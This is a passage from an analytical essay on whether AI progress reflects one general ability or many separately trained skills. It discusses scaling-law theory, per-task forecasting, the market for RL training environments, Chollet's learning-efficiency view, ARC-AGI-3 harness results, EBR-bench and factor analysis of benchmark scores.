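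Burnham doubts that anything in principle stops developers from bringing every task into the training distribution. But in the contingent world they get little help from generalisation, and "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". A forecaster who extends a capability trend is therefore assuming that the trend in spending will continue. If investors cut their funding, progress would slow on every task at once, even without a new technical obstacle.

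### How separate skills can produce a smooth curve

The regularity of scaling laws is an obvious objection to the contingent world. It is hard to see why thousands of unrelated achievements should line up along one formula. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, showed how they could. They suppose that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a skill or lacks it. Some skills are useful far more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. The last assumption is that usefulness falls along a power law. The $k$-th skill on the list helps with a randomly chosen token with probability

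$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets how fast the frequencies fall, and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all $k$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that each token depends on exactly one skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on those tokens from $b$ to $a$. A model with the first $n$ skills has loss $a$ on the tokens that depend on them and $b$ on all the others, so its average loss is

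$$L_n = a\sum_{k\le n} p_k + b\sum_{k>n} p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k$$

The last sum is the share of tokens whose skill the model still lacks. For large $n$, the area under a smooth curve is a good approximation to it:

$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \int_n^\infty x^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dx = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

Putting this into the formula for the loss gives

$$L_n - a \approx \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

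This has the same form as the scaling laws, with $a$ as the loss that no amount of learning removes.

If $\alpha = 1$, frequencies fall as $1/k^2$, so the first skill helps with 61% of tokens, the second with 15% and the third with 7%. In this example, a missing skill adds one unit of loss to each token that depends on it.

| Skills learned | Average excess loss | The next skill helps with one token in |
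|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 200 |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 17,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 1.6 million |

Once the model has learned ten skills, each further tenfold increase in the number of skills cuts the excess loss to about a tenth. On logarithmic axes, the points lie almost on a straight line, even though the model learned each skill in a single jump. The jumps don't show in the average loss because each later skill affects so few tokens.

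Model size and data both limit how many skills a model can learn. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), a model ten times as large can hold ten times as many skills. If a model needs some minimum number of examples of each skill, the number it can learn from $D$ tokens grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$. With $\alpha = 1$, ten times the data is enough for only about three times as many skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) restates the derivation and adds that training repeatedly on the same text creates no new rare skills, so a developer who wants them has to find new material.

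Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of only 0.083 in real language models. At that value, learning ten times as many skills removes 17% of the excess loss, and halving the excess loss requires learning about 4,000 times as many. A small drop in loss can therefore reflect a very large number of new skills, which would fit Pachocki's observation that slight differences in perplexity go with large differences in what models can do.

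The quantization model also weakens the argument from benchmark scores. If every model learns the skills in the same order, we can tell exactly which skills a model has from one number, $n$. Models would then fall on a single scale even though no common ability connected their skills.

However, the order depends on the training data. If a developer adds more code to the data, coding skills are useful more often, so the model learns them sooner. Two models trained on different data could then have the same loss but different skills. Experiments fit this prediction. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what small training runs can predict, loss corresponds closely to capability across different model sizes, designs and tokenizers, as long as the pretraining data stays the same.

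### Evidence from inside the loss curve

Michaud and colleagues first tested their model on artificial data. They trained small networks on 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average loss followed a power law. The mechanism therefore works on data with the assumed structure, but ordinary text may not have that structure.

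For real text, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a set of open language models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens fell abruptly at a particular model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. They suggest that tokens of the second kind depend on several skills at once. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any gradual curve. They acknowledge that treating learning as smooth could be simpler.

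They also looked for the skills themselves. Using the smallest Pythia model, they took 10,000 tokens it predicted well and grouped those that would push its parameters in similar directions during training. One group contained tokens that continued a numerical sequence. If the groups are skills, their sizes should follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is consistent with the theory but also with a wide range of alternatives.

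*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a smooth average can hide sudden learning. The researchers tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. A token's loss typically stayed level, fell sharply over a short stretch of training, then levelled off. The falls had a similar shape, and the number of tokens learned at each stage declined roughly as a power law. The researchers could reconstruct the slope of the overall loss curve from the timing of the falls and one typical shape. The same approach worked when they plotted loss against data or model size.

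Still, this doesn't settle whether models have one ability or many. A model with a single rising ability would also learn to predict easy tokens before hard ones, and its loss on each token would fall as the ability passed that token's level of difficulty. Wang and colleagues show that progress on individual items needn't resemble the average. Showing that abilities are separate would require raising one without changing the others.

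*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) argues that the model wrongly treats skills as independent, since many build on one another.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) add these dependencies in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They define a skill's priority as the share of examples that need it divided by how hard it is to learn given the skills the model already has. For example, a network trained to compute $x^8$ may do better to learn squaring first and apply it three times. When they trained a network on 64 artificial tasks, the fall in average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall on a typical task. When they built tasks out of two components, the loss on one task fell in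 two steps, as the network learned first one component and then the other.

### Fitting a curve to each task

If abilities are separate, a forecaster needs a curve for each task, and some tasks are much easier to forecast than others. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the pretraining loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) met this standard. On the other tasks, scores showed no trend, were too noisy, got worse as loss improved, changed direction, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

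Their standard is strict, because an ordinary S-curve can fail it. But sudden improvement is still a problem for prediction, because a forecaster whose data all come from the flat part of such a curve can't tell when the rise will start.

Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers run the tests. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, had a curve that changed direction in one study and a clean trend in another that offered a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because the models' losses were too similar. Even the choice of text for measuring loss could change which training data looked better.

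Apple researchers got much better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and predicted scores directly from training compute. Their formula is

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $Q$ is accuracy after a correction for guessing, $C$ is training compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are different for each benchmark. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in the quantization model.) Suppose a model scores 50% on two benchmarks, one with an $\alpha$ of 0.30 and the other with 0.15. With a hundred times the compute, the formula predicts 84% on the first and 71% on the second. Equal scores today can therefore conceal very different prospects.

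Krajewski and colleagues fitted this formula to smaller training runs and tested it on models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks the average error was 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on the GSM8K mathematics word problems. These results are impressive, but the fit left out runs that scored within five points of guessing. The formula therefore predicts how a curve continues once it has begun to rise, while the sudden improvements that Lourie and colleagues describe are hard to predict because the rise hasn't begun. A forecast of AGI would also have to extrapolate much further than 6.7 times the compute.

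Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, used a small neural network instead of a formula to predict how task scores develop. Given the first 20% of a training run, the network predicted later scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. Logistic curves fitted separately to each task had an error of 3.6 points, even though the researchers gave them the true future value of the average loss. A version of the network given only a task's past scores, without the loss, beat the logistic curves on nine of ten standard benchmarks.

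That result favours the many-abilities view, because a task's own history was usually more useful than a measure of general progress. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since the logistic curves didn't use early scores from the run they were predicting. The network could also forecast tasks that the researchers had left out of its training, so curves for different tasks must have much in common.

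Forecasts from separate curves can also be averaged to predict an overall score accurately. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fits a curve from compute to loss for each of 17 tasks, converts each loss into accuracy, and averages the results. This method predicted an overall score of 0.3837 for a larger model left out of the fit, and the actual score was 0.3865. One accurate prediction is weak evidence, particularly because the tasks had passed a selection step, but it shows that a forecaster can predict an overall score without assuming a single ability.

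The flat cases may also become easier to forecast. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives models hints of varying strength and fits all the results with one formula that takes compute and the amount of help as inputs. Setting the help to zero gives a forecast for larger models working unaided. If hints let small models succeed some of the time, researchers can learn something about a task that the models can't yet do alone.

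### From Gato to simulated offices

In 2022, DeepMind trained one network, Gato, to do 604 tasks with the same set of parameters. It could play Atari games, caption images, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato learned mostly by imitating recorded examples, many of them from specialised AI systems, so a person or another system usually had to solve a task before Gato could learn it.

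Today's developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to good results. This requires environments, which are simulated settings with a way to score each attempt. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* explains how a developer might teach a model to make better slides. A supplier builds a copy of PowerPoint and hires consultants or designers to write a scoring guide, and the model makes presentations in the copy until its scores improve. For programming, suppliers buy companies' code along with the record of bugs their engineers fixed. The model gets the code with a bug still in it and has to fix the bug.

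*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the AI companies' bet as training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments. Its supporters expect this to produce general problem-solving skills, such as recovering from mistakes during weeks of work. So the companies need not believe in the contingent world, since they may be buying specific tasks in the hope of getting these general skills.

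Suppliers increasingly organise this work by occupation. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) profiles an emergency physician who writes and grades medical cases for Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI. Mercor has tens of thousands of these experts, in fields from law and finance to comedy and wine, and pays some of them hundreds of dollars an hour. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*, a December 2026 summary of reporting by The Atlantic, describes an invented pillow manufacturer with financial records, staff reviews and office gossip, and a simulated lawsuit with more than 100 fictional documents, including a death certificate.

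Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, a sales catalogue, advertises tasks chosen because the best models still fail at them. Suppliers look for a weak ability, create practice tasks for it and move on to the next, which is close to what people who hold the many-abilities view would recommend.

### What coverage costs

The available figures measure different things and don't add up to a total:

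| When | Figure |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, according to a report cited by Barber and Denain |
| February 2026 | A PitchBook analyst valued the industry that supplies reinforcement-learning services to AI companies at $17 billion or more, as Gold reports |
| Autumn 2026 | American suppliers were selling about half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese AI companies, some of it as environments, according to ChinaTalk |

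An individual environment can be fairly cheap. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, estimates that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Three hundred would cost $6 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size.

Training a model in an environment can cost more than the environment itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives an example in which a model makes 64 attempts at each task and uses 500,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, one training run costs $480 per task, and reusing the task in five runs costs $2,400. A million such tasks would need $2.4 billion of compute, not counting the cost of the tasks themselves. Mechanize builds training tasks and argues that developers should spend more on them, so it has an interest in a high estimate. With 50,000 tokens per attempt, the compute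 for a million tasks would cost $240 million.

The largest AI companies could afford even the higher sum, but money isn't the only obstacle. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* asks why models have improved more slowly at using ordinary software than at coding, although it is easy to check whether an online order went through. One answer is that developers can give a thousand agents their own copies of a code repository, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Someone has to build a replica, which still takes a lot of labour.

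Long projects are another difficulty. Second Thoughts points out that a model learns roughly one bit, success or failure, from each attempt. That works when an attempt takes minutes, but learning is very slow when each attempt is a month-long project. More detailed scoring guides can help, as can simulations that run faster than real time. Still, the work that matters most for AGI may be the hardest to cover.

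How much specialised data developers need to buy depends on how far training on one task helps with others. Chetan Rane, who runs Scale AI's environments business, reports some generalisation but also "fundamental limitations" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). By February 2026, more than half of Scale AI's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. Rane also saw models diverging as some companies concentrated on code and others on business or consumer uses. We would expect this if abilities had to be trained one by one, though Rane sells the specialised data that developers would then need.

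### Whether the list of tasks ever ends

Critics object that there is no complete list of things an intelligent system might have to do. Even if a developer covered a million tasks, a customer could still need another.

Supporters can reply that tasks in many occupations share components, such as reading a contract, checking a figure against its source and noticing missing information. A hundred components form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so a model that can combine what it knows may handle far more tasks than it has practised.

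Whether models learn reusable components may depend on how developers train them. Minniti and colleagues varied how often a network saw simple tasks and the more complex tasks built from them. When the two were about equally common, the network learned the simple tasks first and built on them. When the complex tasks were five times as common, it learned most of them directly, apparently through shortcuts. These were small networks on artificial problems, but the result suggests that companies that buy mostly complete workplace tasks for training could end up with a model that does those tasks well but has few components to reuse in new ones.

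Under a definition of AGI based on economically valuable work, the separate abilities also need to cover only most of what people are paid to do, not everything a mind could do. *Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?* takes this reply further and asks what anyone would lose by having every capability they wanted from AGI without generality. It compares a system with 1,000 separate abilities to one with 100 abilities that it can extend to slightly unfamiliar problems. The second system could eventually do far more if it can use each new ability to reach the next, but the first may be more valuable if those extensions soon run out.

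The list must be longer if demand falls off slowly from common skills to rare ones. The quantization model's formula can illustrate this if we apply it to work instead of text, so that $p_k$ is the share of work that depends on the $k$-th skill.

| Skills covered, most common first | Share of work covered if α = 1 | Share of work covered if α = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 46% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | 70% |
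| 1 billion | over 99.9% | 83% |

In the middle column, a thousand skills cover nearly all of the work. In the last column, which uses the exponent Michaud and colleagues measured on text, even a billion skills leave out a sixth of it. Nobody has measured the exponent for paid work, but it may well be higher than for text, because employers standardise jobs and pay for some tasks far more often than others. If it is low, buying environments one by one will bring large gains at first and then smaller and smaller ones, and developers will need models that can work out the rare tasks for themselves.

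## The case that covering tasks is not general intelligence

François Chollet gave the learning-efficiency view its standard form in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He starts by observing that, with enough training data or hand-written rules, developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill on a fixed task, so its score reflects their effort as much as the system's intelligence. For example, a chess program can beat every grandmaster and still be unable to learn draughts.

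Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", a definition that Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, quote and criticise. Leaving out his weights for the value of each task and the likelihood of each course of training, the central idea is a ratio:

$$I \approx \text{average over tasks } T \text{ of } \frac{GD_T}{P_T + E_T}$$

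$P_T$ is the relevant knowledge the system started with, $E_T$ is what it gained from experience, and $GD_T$ is the generalisation difficulty, meaning how much of the solution the training examples leave open. Each is a share of the information needed to solve the task. Suppose two systems reach the same score on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both started with prior knowledge of 0.1. If one needed experience of 0.1 and the other 0.9, their ratios of $GD_T$ to $P_T + E_T$ are 2.5 and 0.5. A table listing the best move for every chess position would play perfectly but have zero intelligence by this measure, because its generalisation difficulty would be zero.

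Chollet's exact definitions depend on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, which no general method can compute. Researchers therefore have to approximate the ratio with tests that limit prior knowledge and count experience.

By this standard, AI training has often looked very inefficient. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, imitated human games and then played about 60,000 years' worth of games against itself to reach the top league. A person who played sixteen hours a day from birth to age 35 would have 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much. StarCraft players keep inventing strategies, and a system that learns this slowly can't adapt in time. The same problem arises in work that changes quickly or leaves few records, such as psychotherapy, where most sessions go unrecorded for privacy. On this argument, a large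 set of slowly learned skills is not general intelligence, because each skill may fail when conditions change.

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, when the best earlier bound was 240. Some supporters had made the stronger claim in 2025 that language models had never produced a correct, original scientific idea, and that claim is now out of date. A system can reach results that are not in its training data even if it needs far more data than a person does.

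### If models could learn on the job

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses the learning-efficiency view to argue that AGI isn't imminent. AI companies buy purpose-built environments to teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, but people don't need to rehearse every program they might use. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not close if they won't. He thinks the spending shows that the companies don't expect models to learn this way soon.

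Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model for that. But each laboratory prepares slides in its own way, so someone would have to repeat the training for each new laboratory and each new small task. He thinks most jobs involve a hundred such judgments a day, and that employers value people because nobody has to build a training process for each judgment.

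Patel considers two replies. The first is that companies only need this training to build an automated AI researcher, which will then discover how to make models learn efficiently. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He adds that companies are also paying to teach models a consultant's skill with PowerPoint, which an AI researcher wouldn't need. One reader answered in a comment that models only have to speed up ordinary research, so that five to fifteen years of remaining work might take one to three. METR's finding that AI help explained most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic makes this answer more plausible than it was in 2025.

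The second reply is that teaching a skill once in training is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools but not for knowledge specific to one company. His inference from spending is still weak, because a company that expected human-like learning within three years could sensibly buy environments now, since it has products to sell in the meantime. The purchases show what models lack today but give little evidence of how long they will lack it. Patel expects partial versions of on-the-job learning first and human-level learning five to ten years later.

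### Whether people are general

Goldfeder, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun and their colleagues agree with Chollet that the speed of learning matters more than a stock of skills. But they deny that fast learners, including people, are general. People adapt very well to the kinds of tasks that mattered in human evolution and poorly to many others. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but ordinary computer programs beat him easily, so Goldfeder and colleagues argue that he seems good at chess only because other people are so bad at it.

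Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. They hold that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems and don't notice the rest.

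They propose a different goal, which they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with this intelligence could learn to outperform people at any important task they do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They want developers to specialise, because a system that devotes all its resources to one task should outperform a system that divides them among many. One advantage of this goal is that progress can be measured by how long a system takes to learn a new task, whereas anyone who defines AGI by what a system can already do has to keep adding tasks to the test.

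Their case against generality relies partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem. Most of those problems have no pattern, and nobody needs to solve them. The theorem leaves open whether one system could do well on all the problems people care about, which share a lot of structure. Their own goal also has the vagueness they criticise in definitions of AGI, because someone has to decide which tasks are important.

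### Learning an unfamiliar game

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests were the first well-known attempt to measure learning efficiency in AI. Each puzzle in the first two versions requires little prior knowledge and gives a few examples of a rule, which the solver has to apply to a new case. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the first version, and that at least two members of the public solved each puzzle in the second. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.0% on the second, according to OpenAI.

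*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) replaced the puzzles with turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, first tried the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, a model loses marks for taking more actions than the baseline but gains nothing by taking fewer.

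The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto gives later scores of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and remarks that extending the trend would predict saturation by the end of the year. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

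The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep, so the model loses any reasoning it didn't write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarise older material when the record gets too long. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

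| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Better memory helped far more than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many outlets did, because the scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the rise was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

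OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much memory matters. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts Sol's overall score with these settings at 38.3%. Chollet accepted such general-purpose settings, provided all customers can use them and companies report the settings and the cost. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark.

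The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions of the human test, since people can remember what they were thinking on the previous move. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after models could finish the games.

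ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but doesn't claim that it is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The test also measures only part of the denominator in Chollet's ratio. It counts actions, which reflect the experience a model gains inside a game but not what it knew beforehand, and outsiders don't know how many similar games Astra was trained on.

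Developers can train for a test of learning, as they can for any other test. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the skill came from the harness. The Decoder suspected that Opus 5's jump to 30.2% came from training aimed at this kind of game, partly because the model improved less on a private set of puzzles based on the video game The Witness. That isn't proof, and Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. If practice on thousands of invented games made a model faster at learning the next one, the training would have produced some of the ability that Chollet wants to measure. It would still be unclear how broad that ability was, and a test with a different format would help to show this.

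### Learning from practice

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced such a test in July. EBR-bench uses Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch chose it because models are unlikely to have memorised it, and because it needs long-term strategy but little spatial reasoning. The models play the opening part of the game repeatedly, keep notes, and are told that only the last playthroughs count. An experienced player achieved 20 of the 21 objectives.

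Over 30 playthroughs, the scores of three leading models stayed roughly flat. Newer models did somewhat better than older ones, but only because they started with higher scores. The main way to lose in this game is to take too much "fatigue", which uses up a player's cards. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, and random play leads to 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1. Models also tried few of the available decks, though the choice of deck can double the maximum score. A guide with an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, but a more specific guide that Epoch wrote later helped more. Epoch took the results as evidence that training data still limited what models could do.

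Three months later, GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that summarises one of its researchers' reports. Epoch then banned the card to measure learning across the whole game. The ban is reasonable, but finding the trick was also an achievement. Earlier models had used the same card without realising its potential, and the best human player in Epoch's study had exploited it too.

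High scores alone don't show that a model learned from practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* therefore describes a separate learning score:

$$\text{learning score} = S_{10} - S_{2}$$

$S_{10}$ is the better of a model's last two results in ten playthroughs, and $S_2$ is the better of its two results when it gets only two. In July the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models gained 2 to 3.

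This is good evidence that models had begun to learn from repeated attempts, although Epoch also changed its instructions and software during those months. The scores may understate what models can do. Generality Labs, which Epoch hired to audit the benchmark, found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant stories and left contradictions uncorrected. It suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch declined because it considers good note-keeping part of the ability it wants to measure.

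The comparison with humans is rough because thirteen people completed the study, all from the benchmark creators' personal and professional networks, and Epoch calculated their learning differently from the models'. Since Astra's release, leading models have averaged above the median participant and occasionally matched the best one.

### How much the distinction matters

These results support the reply, also found in the reader's comment on Patel's post, that learning within a context window may be enough. The context window is the text a model can take into account at once. A model learns there without changing its parameters, so what it learns disappears unless it or its software saves a record. Such a record can be useful. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra built a small library of tools for a maze game, starting with a route finder and adding programs for combat and moving patrols.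 OpenAI also lets Astra keep notes across context windows and search earlier ones. Chollet's definition doesn't require a system to store its skills in its parameters, so learning this way should count as skill acquisition.

It is less clear how far such learning can go. Ten playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers would take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, or up to a working week. But Patel is concerned with what employees learn over months, often without a score to measure their progress.

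Another reply is that a broad enough set of skills would make the distinction irrelevant. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should stop trying to measure intelligence and measure generality, which they define as average performance over the tasks that matter:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is model $M$'s score on task $t$, and $Q$ determines how often each task comes up. Dhar and colleagues found that users did not reliably prefer models with higher ARC-AGI scores. This is weak evidence against Chollet, since users often ask for help with familiar tasks, and most models in 2025 scored too close to zero on ARC-AGI-2 to show a clear correlation. Dhar and colleagues also acknowledge that an average score is not enough, because two models can have the same average when one fails on easy tasks and the other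 on hard ones.

Their formula shows when the two views would agree in practice. If $Q$ contains only familiar tasks, a system can score well without learning anything new. If it contains tasks that nobody anticipated, a system needs to learn quickly to score well, so average performance partly measures learning efficiency. Suppose a job involves a hundred small tasks a day and training has prepared a system for 99% of them. If the unfamiliar tasks come up at random, about 63% of days will include at least one. The system could keep the job if it can learn such a task from a short explanation. Otherwise, a person would need to step in on most days.

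## How many dimensions benchmark scores have

Researchers count the dimensions of benchmark scores by putting the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and working out how many numbers per model they need to reproduce the table. If one number per model is enough, the scores have one dimension.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. To explain this, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single variable, the general factor, accounts for much of the shared variation in scores. Researchers now apply methods descended from his to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests.

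### Three ways to analyse a table of scores

Researchers estimate how many dimensions benchmark scores have from the correlations between benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means two benchmarks' scores rise and fall exactly together across models, and 0 means they show no tendency to move together.

In principal component analysis (PCA), the analyst rescales the columns so that every benchmark varies equally, then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. That sum is the first component. The next component is whichever weighted sum varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until the components account for all the variation. If every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation $r$, and there are $p$ benchmarks, the first component's share of the variation is

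$$\text{share} = r + \frac{1-r}{p}$$

With 15 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.73, the share is 75%. With no correlation at all it would be 7%.

Factor analysis treats the scores as effects of a few unobserved abilities, called factors. A model's rescaled score on benchmark $b$ is

$$x_b = \lambda_{b1} f_1 + \dots + \lambda_{bK} f_K + e_b$$

where $f_1$ to $f_K$ are the model's levels of the $K$ factors. The number $\lambda_{bk}$ is a loading, which measures how strongly benchmark $b$ depends on factor $k$. The last term, $e_b$, covers whatever affects only that benchmark, such as an odd answer format that trips up some models. PCA has no such term, so the quirks of single benchmarks end up in its components. If there is one factor, and two benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on it, they should correlate at 0.72, the product of the two.

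Different sets of factors can describe the same scores equally well. If a model scores 80 in maths and 60 in coding, we could also say that it averages 70, with a lean of 10 points towards maths. Both descriptions use two numbers and contain the same information. In the same way, analysts can rotate one set of factors into another, and they usually choose a rotation in which each factor depends on only a few benchmarks. PCA starts with the largest component, so when all the benchmarks correlate positively it produces something like general ability plus corrections. A rotated factor analysis of the same table might produce separate factors for maths, coding and language. So the two sides in the dispute can be describing the same scores, and whether one of the dimensions is "general" depends partly on which description they choose.

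PCA and ordinary factor analysis also assume straight-line relationships, which is a poor assumption for scores with a floor and a ceiling. In the earlier ECI example, a single ability produced slowing progress on the easy benchmark and accelerating progress on the hard one. No straight line relates the two, so PCA could need a second component. Multidimensional item response theory, which comes from the design of exams, avoids this by giving each benchmark an S-curve:

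$$\text{expected score} = c_b + (1-c_b)\,\sigma\big(a_{b1}\theta_{m1} + \dots + a_{bK}\theta_{mK} - d_b\big)$$

Here $\theta_{mk}$ is model $m$'s level of ability $k$, $a_{bk}$ is the benchmark's loading on that ability, $d_b$ is its difficulty, $c_b$ is the score expected from guessing, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With one ability and no guessing, this is the ECI formula in a slightly different form.

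In this version, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Take a benchmark with no guessing, a difficulty of 2, and loadings of 1.5 on maths and 0.5 on language. A model with a level of 1 in both abilities should score 50%, and so should a model with 2 in maths and −2 in language.

### Deciding how many dimensions to keep

A complete table of 15 benchmarks and hundreds of models will have 15 components, and even in a table of random numbers some will be larger than others. Analysts need a rule for how many components to keep, and different rules give different numbers.

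Kaiser's rule keeps every component that accounts for more variation than one benchmark does on average. In the usual terms, its eigenvalue is above 1. This is a lenient rule, because the eigenvalues always average exactly 1, so in a table of random numbers some will exceed 1 by chance. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) uses a stricter threshold. With $n$ models and $k$ benchmarks, pure noise should produce eigenvalues up to about

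$$\left(1+\sqrt{k/n}\right)^2$$

For 156 models and 10 benchmarks, that is 1.6. For 60 models and 44 benchmarks, it is 3.4.

Parallel analysis is another way to choose how many components to keep. The analyst generates hundreds of random tables of the same shape as the real one and keeps only the components that are larger than their counterparts in the random tables.

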